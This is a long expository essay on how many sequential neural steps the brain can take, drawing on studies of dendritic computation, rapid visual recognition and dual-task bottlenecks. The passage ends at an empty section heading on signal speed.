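The units in most connectionist models do little more than add up their inputs and compare the total with a threshold. In a 2021 study, Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested how far such units fall short of a real neuron. They measured a neuron's complexity by how large an artificial network has to be to imitate it. The network's units form layers, each working on the results of the one before, so the number of layers is the network's serial depth.

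The researchers began with a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell, a common type of excitatory neuron, from a rat's cortex. The simulation included the shape of the cell's dendrites and the behaviour of its membrane channels. They ran the simulation on random input spikes for more than 200 hours of simulated time, then trained networks to predict the cell's voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond, from the same input.

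| Simulated neuron | Network that matched it | Input history the network used |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neuron that adds up inputs and fires at a threshold | One hidden layer with a single unit | 80 milliseconds |
| Pyramidal cell without NMDA receptors | One hidden layer with 128 units | 43 milliseconds |
| Full pyramidal cell | Seven layers with 128 channels each | 153 milliseconds |

Other networks with five to eight layers matched the full cell about as well. Most of the extra depth came from NMDA receptors, channels found at many excitatory synapses. The current through them depends on the voltage of the surrounding dendrite as well as on the chemical signal, so the effect of one synapse depends on whether its neighbours have recently been active. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds. Together, these properties let each dendritic branch respond to particular patterns of input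 in space and time.

Taken literally, these results would turn a hundred neural steps into 500 to 800 layers of artificial network. But the number of layers depends on the kind of network as well as on the neuron. The networks in the study had no memory, so for every millisecond of output they had to recompute the combined effect of the previous 153 milliseconds. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) introduced a model with internal memory that decays at various speeds, as a neuron's voltage does. This model needed a few thousand adjustable numbers to match a detailed simulation of the same type of cell, while the earlier network needed millions. According to *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026), it uses a single hidden layer at each time step to combine new input with its memories.

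An older estimate was lower still. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel showed in 2003 that a network needs at least two layers to predict a pyramidal cell's response, one for the dendrites and one for the cell body. But early studies of this kind predicted average firing rates, which is easier than predicting individual spikes. Human neurons may also be more complex than those of rats. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, networks of every depth tested imitated human cells less accurately than rat cells.

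The exact depth of a neuron is therefore uncertain and may not be a meaningful number, but neurons clearly do more than add up their inputs. Some human dendrites can compute "exclusive or", responding when either of two inputs is active but not when both are. A network of simple threshold units needs at least two layers to compute this. *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite* describes the spike as the final step in a cascade of operations, many of which take place in the dendrites.

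This raises the limit on operations but not the limit on steps between neurons, because the time a neuron takes to respond already includes whatever happens in its dendrites before a spike. Even if every step contained eight operations in sequence, only 800 operations would fit into half a second, and a million is more than a thousand times that.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn published an influential attack on connectionism. They defended the "Classical" view that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, much as a computer program manipulates expressions. They argued that the hundred-step limit has no bearing on whether this view is true.

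Their main objection is that the limit concerns how the brain implements a mind, not how the mind is organised. The same program can run on two computers even if one has much faster circuits. The hardware may also work quite differently from the program that runs on it. Their example is the VAX, a popular computer at the time, which mostly ran serial programs even though every instruction involved simultaneous electrical activity throughout most of the machine. They argue that the limit rules out only the "absurd" hypothesis that brains implement thought in the same way as electronic computers.

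They add that symbolic processes can also run in parallel. They question whether neuron firings are the right thing to count, because chemical processes in the dendrites occur on many different time scales. They conclude that the limit "excludes nothing".

The point about chemical processes is the weakest. A process inside one cell can affect a spoken answer half a second later only if its results reach the muscles, and most neurons have to fire to pass those results on. Faster chemistry within cells could make each step more powerful, but the chain from eye to mouth would still consist of neurons.

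Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, answered the main objection with an example. One way to add two numbers is to repeatedly subtract 1 from the second and add 1 to the first until the second is 0. Adding 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 this way would take a million steps, but most people can add them in less than a second, so they must use another procedure. Chater and Oaksford allow that the real limit might be 1,000 or 10,000 steps rather than 100, but even 10,000 steps would be too few to add these numbers by counting.

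The example shows that the limit rules out procedures with long chains of dependent steps, whether or not they use symbols. It doesn't rule out the Classical view, because the school method of adding digits column by column and carrying where necessary also manipulates symbols, and it needs only seven columns for these numbers.

Chater and Oaksford treat the limit as a practical challenge. They accept that someone might in principle implement a symbolic architecture within it, but Classical algorithms typically needed millions of machine operations, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had not shown how to shorten any of them. Chater and Oaksford remark that if a solution were obvious, computer scientists would already be using it to run their own programs. This practical approach seems right, because whether a theory of quick thinking can meet the limit depends on how much of its work can happen in parallel.

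### What a hundred steps can do

Addition shows how much time parallel work can save. A single worker adding eight numbers must do seven additions in a row. Four workers can add the numbers in pairs, which leaves four sums. Two of them then add those in pairs, and one adds the last two. This still takes seven additions, but only three rounds. In general, n numbers take n − 1 additions in about log₂ n rounds.

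Adding a million numbers in parallel, two at a time, takes 20 rounds. At 5 milliseconds per round, the sum would be ready in a tenth of a second, while a single worker at the same speed would need 83 minutes. Neurons can combine far more than two inputs at once. With Lennie's average of 17,500 synapses per neuron, two rounds could combine the signals of 300 million cells, although noise would make the total only approximate.

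Searching memory works in a similar way. Fodor and Pylyshyn note that people can recognise a pattern from among tens or even hundreds of thousands of alternatives. Comparing a face with 100,000 stored faces one by one, at 5 milliseconds each, would take more than eight minutes. If the brain made all the comparisons at the same time, then repeatedly eliminated the weaker match in each pair, it would find the best match after 17 rounds of elimination, or 85 further milliseconds. Feldman and colleagues describe a more direct method, in which units inhibit one another until only the most active remains.

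They apply the same idea to language. In "Bob threw a ball", the words "threw" and "ball" each have at least two meanings. Their network activates all of these meanings at once, so it never has to work through the possible interpretations one at a time. Positive links connect meanings that fit together, and negative links connect those that do not. Throwing an object fits with a sphere, so those two meanings reinforce each other and suppress the rest. If the sentence continues "for charity", the added words strengthen the meaning of "ball" as a dance, and a different combination becomes the most active.

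The number of neurons limits how much the brain can do in parallel. A visual system with a separate neuron for every straight line between two points on the retina could detect any line in a single step. But Feldman counts about a million fibres from each eye. Pairing them gives about 10¹² lines, or half that if each pair is counted once, and he estimates that the whole brain has only 10¹¹ neurons. The brain therefore has to detect short segments first and combine them into longer lines, which takes more steps but far fewer cells.

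Because each neuron connects to so many others, a signal can spread widely in a few steps. If every cortical neuron contacted 17,500 others and none of the contacts overlapped, three steps would be enough to reach all 19 billion. Real contacts overlap a great deal, so the true number is higher, but a hundred steps leave plenty of time for activity to cross the cortex and return. The same neurons can take part several times, so the brain doesn't need a hundred separate layers of cells to perform a hundred steps.

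### Work that has to wait its turn

Some problems seem to get little help from parallel work. Take a 100-digit number, square it, keep the middle 100 digits, and repeat this a thousand times. Many workers can share the multiplication within each round, but nobody can begin the second round until the first is finished. In mathematical terms, the task is to apply a function f to its own last result n times:

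x, f(x), f(f(x)), f(f(f(x))), …

Some problems of this form have shortcuts. Adding 3 a thousand times is the same as adding 3,000 once. A more general shortcut works for any function with few possible inputs. If x had only two digits, a hundred workers could each work out f for one possible value. By looking up one another's answers, they could then produce a table for two applications of f, use that to produce a table for four, and so on. Ten doublings would cover a thousand applications. For 100-digit numbers, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut that works for every function.

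Nobody has proved that such shortcuts cannot exist either. Researchers in complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much time and memory problems require, do not know whether every problem that a serial computer can solve efficiently also has a fast parallel solution. Most expect that some problems do not.

A person who answers within half a second can use a huge number of operations, but only if most of them don't depend on one another. People can recognise a face or choose the meaning of a word that quickly, but they can't work through a long calculation in which each step depends on the result of the last. They can give the answer that fast only if they have already memorised it.

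The maximum number of steps grows with the time available. Ten minutes would allow 120,000 steps of 5 milliseconds each, and someone with a pencil and paper could keep squaring for days.

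## What rapid vision shows about the number of steps

About a hundred neural steps can fit into half a second, but the brain may not use them all. To count the steps it does use, researchers need a task that people finish quickly and a way to follow the signal through the brain. They have the best measurements for recognising objects in pictures.

### Animal or no animal

Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, showed viewers photographs they had never seen before, each for 20 milliseconds, too briefly for them to move their eyes. They had to respond if a picture contained an animal and do nothing if it didn't. They were right 94 per cent of the time, with a median reaction time of 445 milliseconds.

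The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp, to exclude the time it takes to move the hand. The signals for pictures with and without animals began to differ about 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared, so by then the brain must have done enough processing to tell the two kinds apart. In a typical trial, the viewer responded almost 300 milliseconds after that.

Some responses came much sooner than the median. In *The characteristics and limits of rapid visual categorization*, Fabre-Thorpe (2011) reviews later versions of the experiment and explains how to separate fast responses from lucky guesses. Half of the pictures contain an animal, so guesses should be right and wrong equally often. The minimum reaction time is therefore the earliest point at which correct responses clearly outnumber mistakes. It is usually 250 to 290 milliseconds in people and about 180 in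 monkeys, perhaps because signals travel a shorter distance in a smaller brain. Three weeks of daily practice with the same photographs did not lower the minimum. People detect vehicles as quickly as they detect animals, which suggests that the speed doesn't depend on an inborn animal detector.

The figure of 150 milliseconds applies only to rough judgements about broad categories. People need more time to decide that a picture shows a dog than that it shows an animal. Their earliest responses are just as fast and accurate for black-and-white pictures as for colour ones. Fabre-Thorpe argues that these responses rely on a pathway from the eye that carries coarse, colourless information and reaches the cortex about 20 milliseconds before the finer detail.

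### From the eye to the temporal lobe

Signals from the retina first reach the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain. They continue to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head, then through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), on the lower side of the brain. Neurons early in this chain respond to simple features such as lines and angles, and neurons in IT respond to whole objects such as faces. Thorpe and Gautrais's *Rapid Visual Processing using Spike Asynchrony* gives approximate latencies for each stage in primates.

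| Stage | Latency after the picture appears (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Lateral geniculate nucleus | 30–50 |
| V1 | 40–60 |
| V2 | 50–70 |
| V4 | 60–80 |
| Posterior IT | 70–90 |
| Anterior IT | 80–100 |

Each area begins to respond about 10 milliseconds after the one before it. But a signal probably takes more than one neural step to cross an area, because it passes through several layers of cells. Thorpe and Gautrais count roughly ten processing stages between the retina and the temporal lobe. Signals also take time to travel, since fibres within the cortex carry spikes at less than a metre per second. Thorpe and Gautrais estimate that this leaves each stage only 5 to 10 milliseconds to compute. The hundred-step limit assumes 5 milliseconds per step, the fast end of this range.

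Areas later in the chain start responding before earlier ones have finished. The fastest cells in anterior IT, at the end of the chain, respond at 80 milliseconds, when the slowest cells in V4 are only just starting. The first relay responds only after 30 to 50 milliseconds, even though the signal has by then gone through only a few cells in the retina.

### One spike or none

A stage that lasts 10 milliseconds gives each neuron very little time to send a message. If a neuron fires at random at an average rate R, the probability that it stays silent for a time Δt is

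P(no spike) = e^(−RΔt)

The table applies this formula, and the matching ones for one or more spikes, to a window of 10 milliseconds.

| Firing rate (spikes per second) | No spike | One spike | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | almost never |
| 10 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% | 26% |

Most cortical neurons fire fewer than 100 times per second even when they are active, so most of them send one spike or none before the next stage has to respond. This is a problem for the traditional view that a neuron signals through its firing rate, because a receiving cell needs at least two spikes from a neuron to estimate that rate.

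Thorpe and Gautrais propose that the order in which different neurons fire carries the message. A neuron with strong input reaches its threshold sooner than one with weak input, so the cells that best match the picture fire first. Six neurons can each fire once in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 different orders. If every order were equally likely and the receiving cells could tell them all apart, one round of spikes would carry log₂ 720, or 9.5 bits. Counting how many of the six neurons had fired would give only seven possible results, or at most 2.8 bits.

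A simulation of about 700,000 neurons tested the idea. Each retinal cell fired exactly once per picture, and cells responding to high-contrast parts of the picture fired first. Each spike made the receiving cell less sensitive to the next one, so the earliest inputs had the most influence. The main outlines of the picture appeared in the retinal spikes within 40 milliseconds, and later layers detected contours at particular angles.

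The simulation shows that one spike per cell is enough for the early stages of vision, but it only found contours and did not identify objects. Real spikes are also less precisely timed. In the guinea pig retinas that Koch and colleagues recorded, spikes shifted by 15 to 40 milliseconds between showings of the same film, which would scramble many of the 720 orders. Timing may be more precise after a sudden flash than during a film, but 9.5 bits is still an upper limit.

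The main objection to the argument against firing rates is that a group of neurons can signal a rate together, since the receiving cell adds up their spikes. Thorpe and Gautrais accept that this is possible but think it takes too many neurons. Distinguishing n levels by counting spikes takes at least n − 1 neurons, and more if they fire randomly. A hundred neurons each firing 100 times per second produce about 100 spikes in 10 milliseconds, but this count typically varies by its square root, 10, so they can signal the rate only to within about 10 per cent. Signalling it to within 1 per cent would take 10,000 neurons.

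The cortex has billions of neurons, so it probably has enough for this. Kar and colleagues (2019) counted spikes in 10-millisecond windows at 424 sites in the IT cortex of two monkeys. For more than 90 per cent of the pictures, weighted sums of these counts identified the object as accurately as the monkeys did. Each site picked up several neurons, and the researchers showed the pictures repeatedly, so we can't tell from the experiment how many neurons a brain needs to recognise an object at a single glance. But 10 milliseconds is long enough for either a spike count or a firing order, so the number of steps is about the same whichever code the brain uses.

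### Pictures that need a second pass

The brain's visual areas also have recurrent connections, which send signals backwards from later areas to earlier ones and sideways between cells in the same area. Processing that uses only the forward connections is called feedforward. Fabre-Thorpe argues that 150 milliseconds leave time for little more than one forward sweep. If she is right, the number of steps in rapid recognition is roughly the number of stages between the eye and IT.

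Kar and colleagues tried to disprove this using 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, including bears, cars and chairs, often with cluttered backgrounds or parts of the object hidden. People and monkeys saw each picture for 100 milliseconds and then chose between two objects. The researchers gave the same task to AlexNet, an artificial vision network with eight layers and no recurrent connections. They found 266 "challenge" pictures on which the monkeys did much better than AlexNet, and 149 "control" pictures on which both did about equally well.

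They then measured when the object's identity became readable from the activity in the monkeys' IT cortex. The median was 115 milliseconds for control pictures and 145 for challenge pictures. IT neurons began responding to both sets at the same time, to within a fifth of a millisecond, so a late start does not explain the extra 30 milliseconds. The delay persisted when the monkeys looked at the pictures without doing a task, and it was still 24 milliseconds when the researchers matched the two sets for contrast and similar properties. People also took 25 milliseconds longer to respond to the challenge pictures.

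Kar and colleagues conclude that the brain uses recurrent connections to solve the harder pictures. They estimate that successive stages are 10 to 15 milliseconds apart, so the delay is long enough for at least two more stages. At 5 milliseconds per neural step, the delay would be long enough for six steps.

The evidence for recurrence is indirect, because the experiment did not block any recurrent connections. The extra processing could happen within IT, or in loops between IT and the areas on either side of it. It might also need no loops, since the harder pictures may depend on fine detail, which arrives about 20 milliseconds late through its own pathway. However, neurons in V4 responded to both sets of pictures at the same times, so there was no sign of a delay before IT. Recurrence seems more likely, but under either explanation some pictures take longer than the first sweep.

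### Pictures shown for 13 milliseconds

Another way to test whether one sweep is enough is to show each picture very briefly. Potter, Wyble and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*, showed people six or twelve photographs in quick succession, each for between 13 and 80 milliseconds. The viewers had to say whether a particular scene, such as a bear catching fish, had appeared. Some were told what to look for just before the sequence, and others only afterwards. Both groups did better than chance even at 13 milliseconds per picture, which is a single frame of the monitor.

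Each new photograph should interrupt, or mask, the processing of the last one in the early visual areas. Potter and colleagues cite an estimate that a signal would need at least 50 milliseconds to travel from those areas to higher ones and back. They argue that if recognition required this loop, performance should have collapsed when each picture was shown for less than 50 milliseconds, but it only declined gradually. They conclude that a single forward sweep can be enough to understand a picture, although they acknowledge that their results can't entirely rule out feedback.

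Critics replied that photographs make poor masks. A patch of empty sky, for example, does little to interrupt the processing of whatever appeared in the same place a moment earlier. When other psychologists repeated the experiment with photographs as masks, they got the same result at 13 milliseconds. When they used masks packed with coloured lines, viewers did no better than chance at 13 or 27 milliseconds but succeeded at 53.

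A follow-up with the line masks found that the shortest workable exposure was about 31 milliseconds for a natural scene and about 35 for the colour or tilt of a single line, a difference that was not significant. This somewhat supports the feedforward view, because feedback from higher areas should have added 20 to 30 milliseconds to the exposure needed for the scene. The single-sweep claim still stands for simple judgements, though the 13-millisecond claim looks weak.

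A picture starts a wave of activity that continues after the screen has changed, so these exposure times don't measure how long processing takes. Potter and colleagues compare the visual system to a car wash, in which several cars can be at different stages at once. A new car may enter every minute although each one takes ten minutes to go through. Dividing 13 milliseconds by 5 milliseconds per step would give fewer than three steps, which is too few to get the signal out of the retina and into the cortex.

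Brief exposures can even make processing take longer. In *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues showed 17 people sequences of eleven pictures and asked whether each sequence included a face. Only the middle picture could be a face. The researchers recorded the brain's magnetic fields and measured how well these distinguished faces from other objects.

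| Time each picture was on the screen (milliseconds) | Peak of the difference between faces and objects (milliseconds after the picture appeared) |
|---|---|
| 500 (shown alone) | 136 |
| 34 | 169 |
| 17 | 197 |

At 17 milliseconds per picture, the middle picture and the five after it lasted 102 milliseconds, so the brain's separation of faces from objects peaked almost a tenth of a second after the sequence had ended. Mohsenzadeh and colleagues attribute the delay to recurrent processing, which would be needed more when the input is poor. The early visual cortex showed a second burst of information about the picture at nearly the same time as the peak in IT, which supports this explanation, although the burst was not statistically significant at the fastest rate. The delay could also occur without feedback if a weak signal takes longer to build up.

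### The depth of the brain and of artificial networks

Recurrence complicates the comparison between the brain and artificial networks because a loop reuses the same cells, adding steps without adding areas. If a network has four areas and the last one processes its own output four more times, the signal goes through eight stages, as it would in a feedforward network with eight layers whose last five were identical.

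Kar and colleagues used this equivalence to test their explanation. AlexNet's activity accounted for 44 per cent of the explainable variation in the monkeys' IT responses between 90 and 110 milliseconds after a picture appeared, but for less than 20 per cent later. Networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late responses about 6 percentage points better than networks with eight. CORnet, which has only four areas but has recurrent connections, also predicted them better than the eight-layer networks did. The early response therefore resembles the output of a shallow network, and the late response is closer to that of a deeper one. The match is loose, because most of the variation in the late responses remained unexplained. The feedforward networks in the comparison also date from the 2010s.

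Some of the deeper networks have many more layers than the visual system has stages. ResNet-101 has about a hundred layers, while Thorpe and Gautrais count roughly ten stages from the retina to the temporal lobe. But a layer does much less than a stage made of real neurons. Beniaguev found five to eight layers per neuron, so ten stages would correspond to 50 to 80 layers. That conversion is too uncertain to show which system is deeper, but it shows that a hundred layers need not mean ten times as much sequential work as ten stages.

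### Counting the steps

The latencies allow a rough count of the neural steps in recognition. About 40 milliseconds pass before the first relay responds, and the signal goes through about four cells in that time, including the relay cell. If each later step takes s milliseconds, the number of steps by time t is

4 + (t − 40) / s

| Event | Time (milliseconds) | Steps at 10 ms each | Steps at 5 ms each |
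|---|---|---|---|
| First responses in anterior IT | 90 | 9 | 14 |
| Easy pictures readable in monkey IT | 115 | about 12 | 19 |
| Hard pictures readable in monkey IT | 145 | about 15 | 25 |
| Scalp signals for animals differ in people | 150 | 15 | 26 |

The human figure is probably too high, because signals take longer to cross a larger brain and the scalp electrodes may pick up the difference only after it has arisen. VanRullen notes that object-selective cells in monkeys respond within about 100 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 170 for the signals recorded from people's scalps. Potter and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who saw two pictures began to look towards the one with a face after as little as 100 milliseconds. By the same formula, that allows 10 to 16 steps, including those that control the eyes.

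Rapid recognition therefore seems to take 10 to 25 sequential steps, with harder pictures towards the upper end. That is at most a quarter of the hundred steps that fit into half a second.

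## Why deliberate thought takes one step at a time

Recognising a picture takes a fraction of a second, but solving even a simple equation can take several seconds of deliberate work. Someone solving 3x − 10 = 2 first works out that 3x = 12, holds that result in mind and then divides by 3. These steps have to come in order because the division uses the earlier result. But people also seem to take unrelated steps one at a time. Psychologists have studied this mostly by giving people two easy tasks at almost the same moment.

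### Two signals a tenth of a second apart

Suppose a person has to say "high" or "low" when a tone sounds, and press one of two keys depending on the colour of a lamp. Suppose also that either task alone takes 500 milliseconds: 100 to perceive the signal, 300 to choose the response and 100 to make it. The lamp lights up 100 milliseconds after the tone.

| Time after the tone (milliseconds) | Tone task | Lamp task |
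|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | Hearing the tone | – |
| 100–200 | Choosing the word | Seeing the colour |
| 200–400 | Choosing the word | Waiting |
| 400–500 | Saying the word | Choosing the key |
| 500–700 | – | Choosing the key |
| 700–800 | – | Pressing the key |

The person presses the key 700 milliseconds after the lamp lights up, 200 milliseconds later than without the tone. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. It occurs even though one task uses the ears and voice and the other uses the eyes and hands.

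The timeline follows the central bottleneck model, which *Electrophysiological evidence for adult age-related sparing and decrements in emotion perception* credits to Pashler and to earlier work by Welford. In this model, people can perceive one signal while choosing or making a response to another, but they can choose only one response at a time.

If both signals take equally long to perceive, the model predicts that

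delay = C − gap

where C is the time it takes to choose the word and the gap is the time between the signals. Once the gap is longer than C, there is no delay. Moving the lamp 50 milliseconds closer to the tone should therefore add exactly 50 milliseconds to the reaction time, because the key press still has to wait for the same decision. Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues (2010), in *The Brain's Router*, list this one-for-one tradeoff among the standard experimental findings.

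### Finding the stage that has to wait

A delay alone doesn't show which stage of a task causes it, so Sigman and Dehaene (2005), in *Parsing a Cognitive Task*, made different parts of a task harder and measured where the extra time went. Their volunteers decided whether a number was larger or smaller than 45, and whether a tone was high or low. The researchers slowed reading by showing some numbers as words instead of digits, made the decision harder by using some numbers close to 45, and lengthened the response by requiring two taps instead of one in some trials.

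If decisions are the only step that must happen one at a time, then when the number comes first, slower reading or a harder decision should delay the tone task, but a longer response should not. When the number comes second and the gap is short, slower reading should add no delay, because people can read the number while they are still deciding about the tone.

| Change to the number task | Added to the tone task when the tone follows closely (ms) | Added to the number task when it follows closely (ms) | Added to the number task when it follows after a long gap (ms) |
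|---|---|---|---|
| Words instead of digits | 87 | no significant effect | 68 |
| Number close to 45 | 100 | 86 | 92 |
| Two taps instead of one | no significant effect | 255 | 215 |

The results match the model in every cell. The disappearance of the delay from harder reading is especially good evidence, because if a general explanation were right, such as people getting flustered by two tasks, harder reading would slow them more under time pressure.

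Brain imaging provides similar evidence. Yue, Newton and Marois (2025), in *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking*, scanned 26 people who moved their eyes to one of eight positions in response to a sound and pressed one of eight buttons in response to a colour. Functional MRI tracks neural activity through changes in blood oxygen, usually too slowly to separate two quick tasks, so the researchers took an image every 199 milliseconds, about ten times faster than usual. They also trained a program to identify which sound or colour a person was responding to from the pattern of activity, which let them follow each task separately.

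People took 1,607 milliseconds to respond to the second of two signals when the signals were 300 milliseconds apart, and 1,072 milliseconds when they were 1,500 milliseconds apart. The auditory cortex processed a sound without delay even when the sound came second. In the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas active in many kinds of difficult task, activity specific to the second task peaked about 700 milliseconds later than when people did that task alone. The areas that control the hands and eyes seemed to help choose the response as well as carry it out. The evidence that perception was not delayed comes only from hearing, because eye movements interfered with measurements of the visual cortex.

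### The length of a step

From the same experiments, Sigman and Dehaene estimated that when the number was shown in digits and the response was a single tap, the decision took 550 milliseconds, and perception and movement together took 180. They model the decision as a random walk, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold. A number close to 45 provides weaker evidence, so the total climbs more slowly and the decision time varies more.

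The figure of 550 milliseconds is probably somewhat too high. Earlier recordings of brain activity suggested that identifying a digit takes about 190 milliseconds, which would leave no time for the tap. The volunteers also responded about 150 milliseconds more slowly to whichever task came first, however long the gap. A passive queue would not cause this. *Choice and Uncertainty Clog the Bottleneck of Central Processing* (Dantzker, 2006) reports that Sigman and Dehaene linked the extra time to the fixed order in which people had to respond. In a follow-up experiment that added uncertainty about the tasks, they found evidence that the brain also has to actively prepare for each task (Sigman and Dehaene, 2006, *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck*). Some of the 550 milliseconds may therefore be preparation.

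Choosing among eight responses takes longer. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, a gap of 300 milliseconds caused a delay of 535 milliseconds, so by the formula above the average decision took about 835 milliseconds. They averaged over both orders of the tasks, so differences in how long sounds and colours take to perceive cancel out. Zylberberg and colleagues give a general range of 100 to 500 milliseconds for each mental operation in a chain.

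| Time per deliberate step (milliseconds) | Deliberate steps in a minute | Neural steps in each one, at 5 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 20 |
| 500 | 120 | 100 |
| 550 | about 110 | 110 |
| 835 | about 70 | about 170 |

The brain can take 12,000 neural steps in a minute, but only about 70 to 600 deliberate ones. Rapid recognition seems to need 10 to 25 neural steps, and a slow deliberate step lasts several times as long. The brain probably spends much of that time accumulating evidence, while the same groups of neurons can exchange signals many times.

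Practised people can work near the fast end of this range. The card-memory champion who studied a deck for 12.74 seconds spent an average of 245 milliseconds on each card. Zheng and Meister list the steps as moving the eyes, recognising the card, storing it briefly and adding it to a story or an imagined walk. If the last three steps happened in sequence, they would average about 80 milliseconds each. Either practice makes the steps very short, or the champion recognises one card while still storing the previous one.

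### A bottleneck, a strategy or a shared resource

According to the central bottleneck model, the brain's structure prevents it from choosing two responses at once. Some psychologists think that it could but usually doesn't. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* describes theories in which people adopt serial processing as a strategy. They might do this to keep the tasks from interfering, so that the tone doesn't influence which key they press.

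People might also divide a limited capacity between the tasks. In the example with the tone and lamp, suppose that both decisions run at half speed whenever they overlap. The choice of a word is one-third complete when the person has seen the colour, so the remaining 200 milliseconds of work take 400. The person finishes saying the word at 700 milliseconds instead of 500. Once the word is chosen, the choice of a key returns to full speed, and the person finishes pressing the key at 800 milliseconds, as before.

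Sharing therefore delays the word without bringing the key press forward, so we can distinguish sharing from waiting only by the timing of the earlier response. Yue and colleagues found that a short gap slowed that response by only 32 milliseconds, and Sigman and Dehaene found that the gap had no effect on it. These results count against equal sharing, but they don't rule out unequal sharing, because experimenters usually tell people which task to answer first, and people may give that task almost all their capacity.

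The calculation also shows why a sensible person would choose to do tasks one at a time. If total capacity is fixed, doing two tasks in turn finishes one sooner and the other no later. Serial behaviour by itself is therefore weak evidence that the brain cannot work in parallel. Yue and colleagues cite better evidence from experiments in which parallel processing would have been more efficient and the experimenters paid people to do it, but people still did the tasks one at a time. If this is a strategy, people seem unable to give it up even when they have good reason to.

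According to another group of theories, the brain has several resources, and tasks interfere when they need the same one. *The Neural Correlates of Problem States* notes, for example, that people can talk while walking but have trouble talking while reading. It identifies one such resource as the "problem state", which stores intermediate results such as 3x = 12, and cites evidence that people can retrieve only one fact from memory at a time. These theories explain why some pairs of tasks are easy to do together. They are also compatible with a central bottleneck, if choosing a response needs a resource that only one task can use at a time. There may be more than one bottleneck. Szameitat, Vanloo and Müller (2016), in *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance*, distinguish the limit on choosing responses from a later one on starting them.

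### When two tasks seem to cost nothing

A structural bottleneck can exist without causing a delay, so people who do two tasks at once without slowing down don't disprove it. Suppose practice shortens the choice of a word from 300 milliseconds to 100. With a gap of 100 milliseconds between the tasks, the person chooses the word just before they finish seeing the colour, so they can start choosing a key immediately, even though they still make only one decision at a time.

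Presenting both signals at once is a harder test, but it can still fail to reveal the bottleneck. Sigman and Dehaene estimated that reading a number takes 150 to 220 milliseconds longer than hearing a tone. Someone who had practised the tone task until the decision took only 150 milliseconds would make that decision before they finished reading a number that appeared at the same moment. An experimenter who saw no delay might wrongly conclude that the person had made both decisions in parallel.

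Practice could also remove a decision from the queue by building a direct route from a signal to its response. To distinguish this from practice merely making the decision faster, an experimenter could delay the tone until its decision should coincide with the one about the number. There would then be a short delay in responding if the decisions still had to queue, and none if practice had built a direct route. Walking while talking is poor evidence for either explanation, because most footsteps may not require a decision.

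### Why not a thousand thoughts at once?

Even if the bottleneck is structural, it isn't clear why a brain with so many neurons should have one. Zheng and Meister point to a simulated circuit of only 2,000 neurons that makes simple perceptual decisions much as macaques do. The whole cortex has 19 billion neurons, enough for more than nine million such circuits. They add that a fruit fly flies, navigates, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and that the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 fly brains.

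Thinking in parallel would also be useful. At a party, people can follow one voice through the noise, but they can't follow every conversation. The brain selects a speaker before dividing the sound into words, even though the early auditory system handles many frequencies at once. A chess player who could examine ten lines of play at the same time would have a great advantage under time pressure, but even grandmasters examine them one at a time.

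Zheng and Meister hypothesize that brains first evolved for steering. An early sea animal following a smell could move in only one direction at a time, so it needed to make only one decision at a time. Human thought may have inherited this design. They note that memory champions often store lists by imagining a walk through a familiar neighbourhood, which may mean that the brain handles abstract material best when it resembles a route. But an animal that can take only one route could still benefit from comparing several imagined routes at once. The hypothesis also doesn't explain what in the brain causes the limit, as Zheng and Meister acknowledge.

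They also propose that the neurons are busy with routing, or connecting the right inputs to the right outputs for each small task. Making tea involves 45 brief subtasks, and a driver switches between judging distances and reading signs. Each subtask needs different sensory information and different movements.

Zylberberg and colleagues had already proposed that routing causes the bottleneck. Their argument starts from people's ability to follow almost any new instruction, such as "raise your left hand when you see a red square". Suppose someone can recognise 10,000 things and perform 1,000 actions. That makes 10 million possible pairings, and a separate 2,000-neuron circuit for each would take 20 billion neurons, slightly more than the cortex has. The brain must therefore reuse the same neurons for many pairings. If it activated two pairings at once, those neurons might mix them up, connecting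 the tone to the key and the colour to the word.

Modellers built a network of simulated spiking neurons with a "router" between the senses and the responses. While the router handled one signal, sensory neurons held the other in memory, and the response to the first signal then reset the router. The network reproduced the one-for-one tradeoff between the gap separating the signals and the delay in the second response. It also reproduced the different effects of harder perception and harder decisions. However, the modellers built in the competition that stopped both tasks from using the router at once. They also gave each pairing of signal and response its own group of router neurons, so the simulation did not test whether reusing neurons makes the competition necessary.

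This is still the most convincing proposal, because it explains why a brain with many decision circuits might be unable to use them all at once. It works better for new instructions than for chess, where an expert applies much the same skills to every line of play and could in principle have several copies of the necessary circuits.

*Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) offers a related explanation. A symbol has to mean the same thing whether it comes from sight or hearing, so all symbolic thought passes through one common pathway, which can combine symbols only one operation at a time. But a shared meaning doesn't require a single processor, since two people can do different sums at the same time using the same numerals.

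Zheng and Meister also suggest that the prefrontal cortex might contain thousands of small modules, each dedicated to a different subtask, though they call this idea "very speculative". Most experiments would miss such modules because researchers train an animal to make the same simple choice over and over. To find the modules, they would have to record many individual neurons while an animal or person switched rapidly between varied tasks, as people do when they drive or make tea.

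## How fast signals travel in the brain, and what they cost

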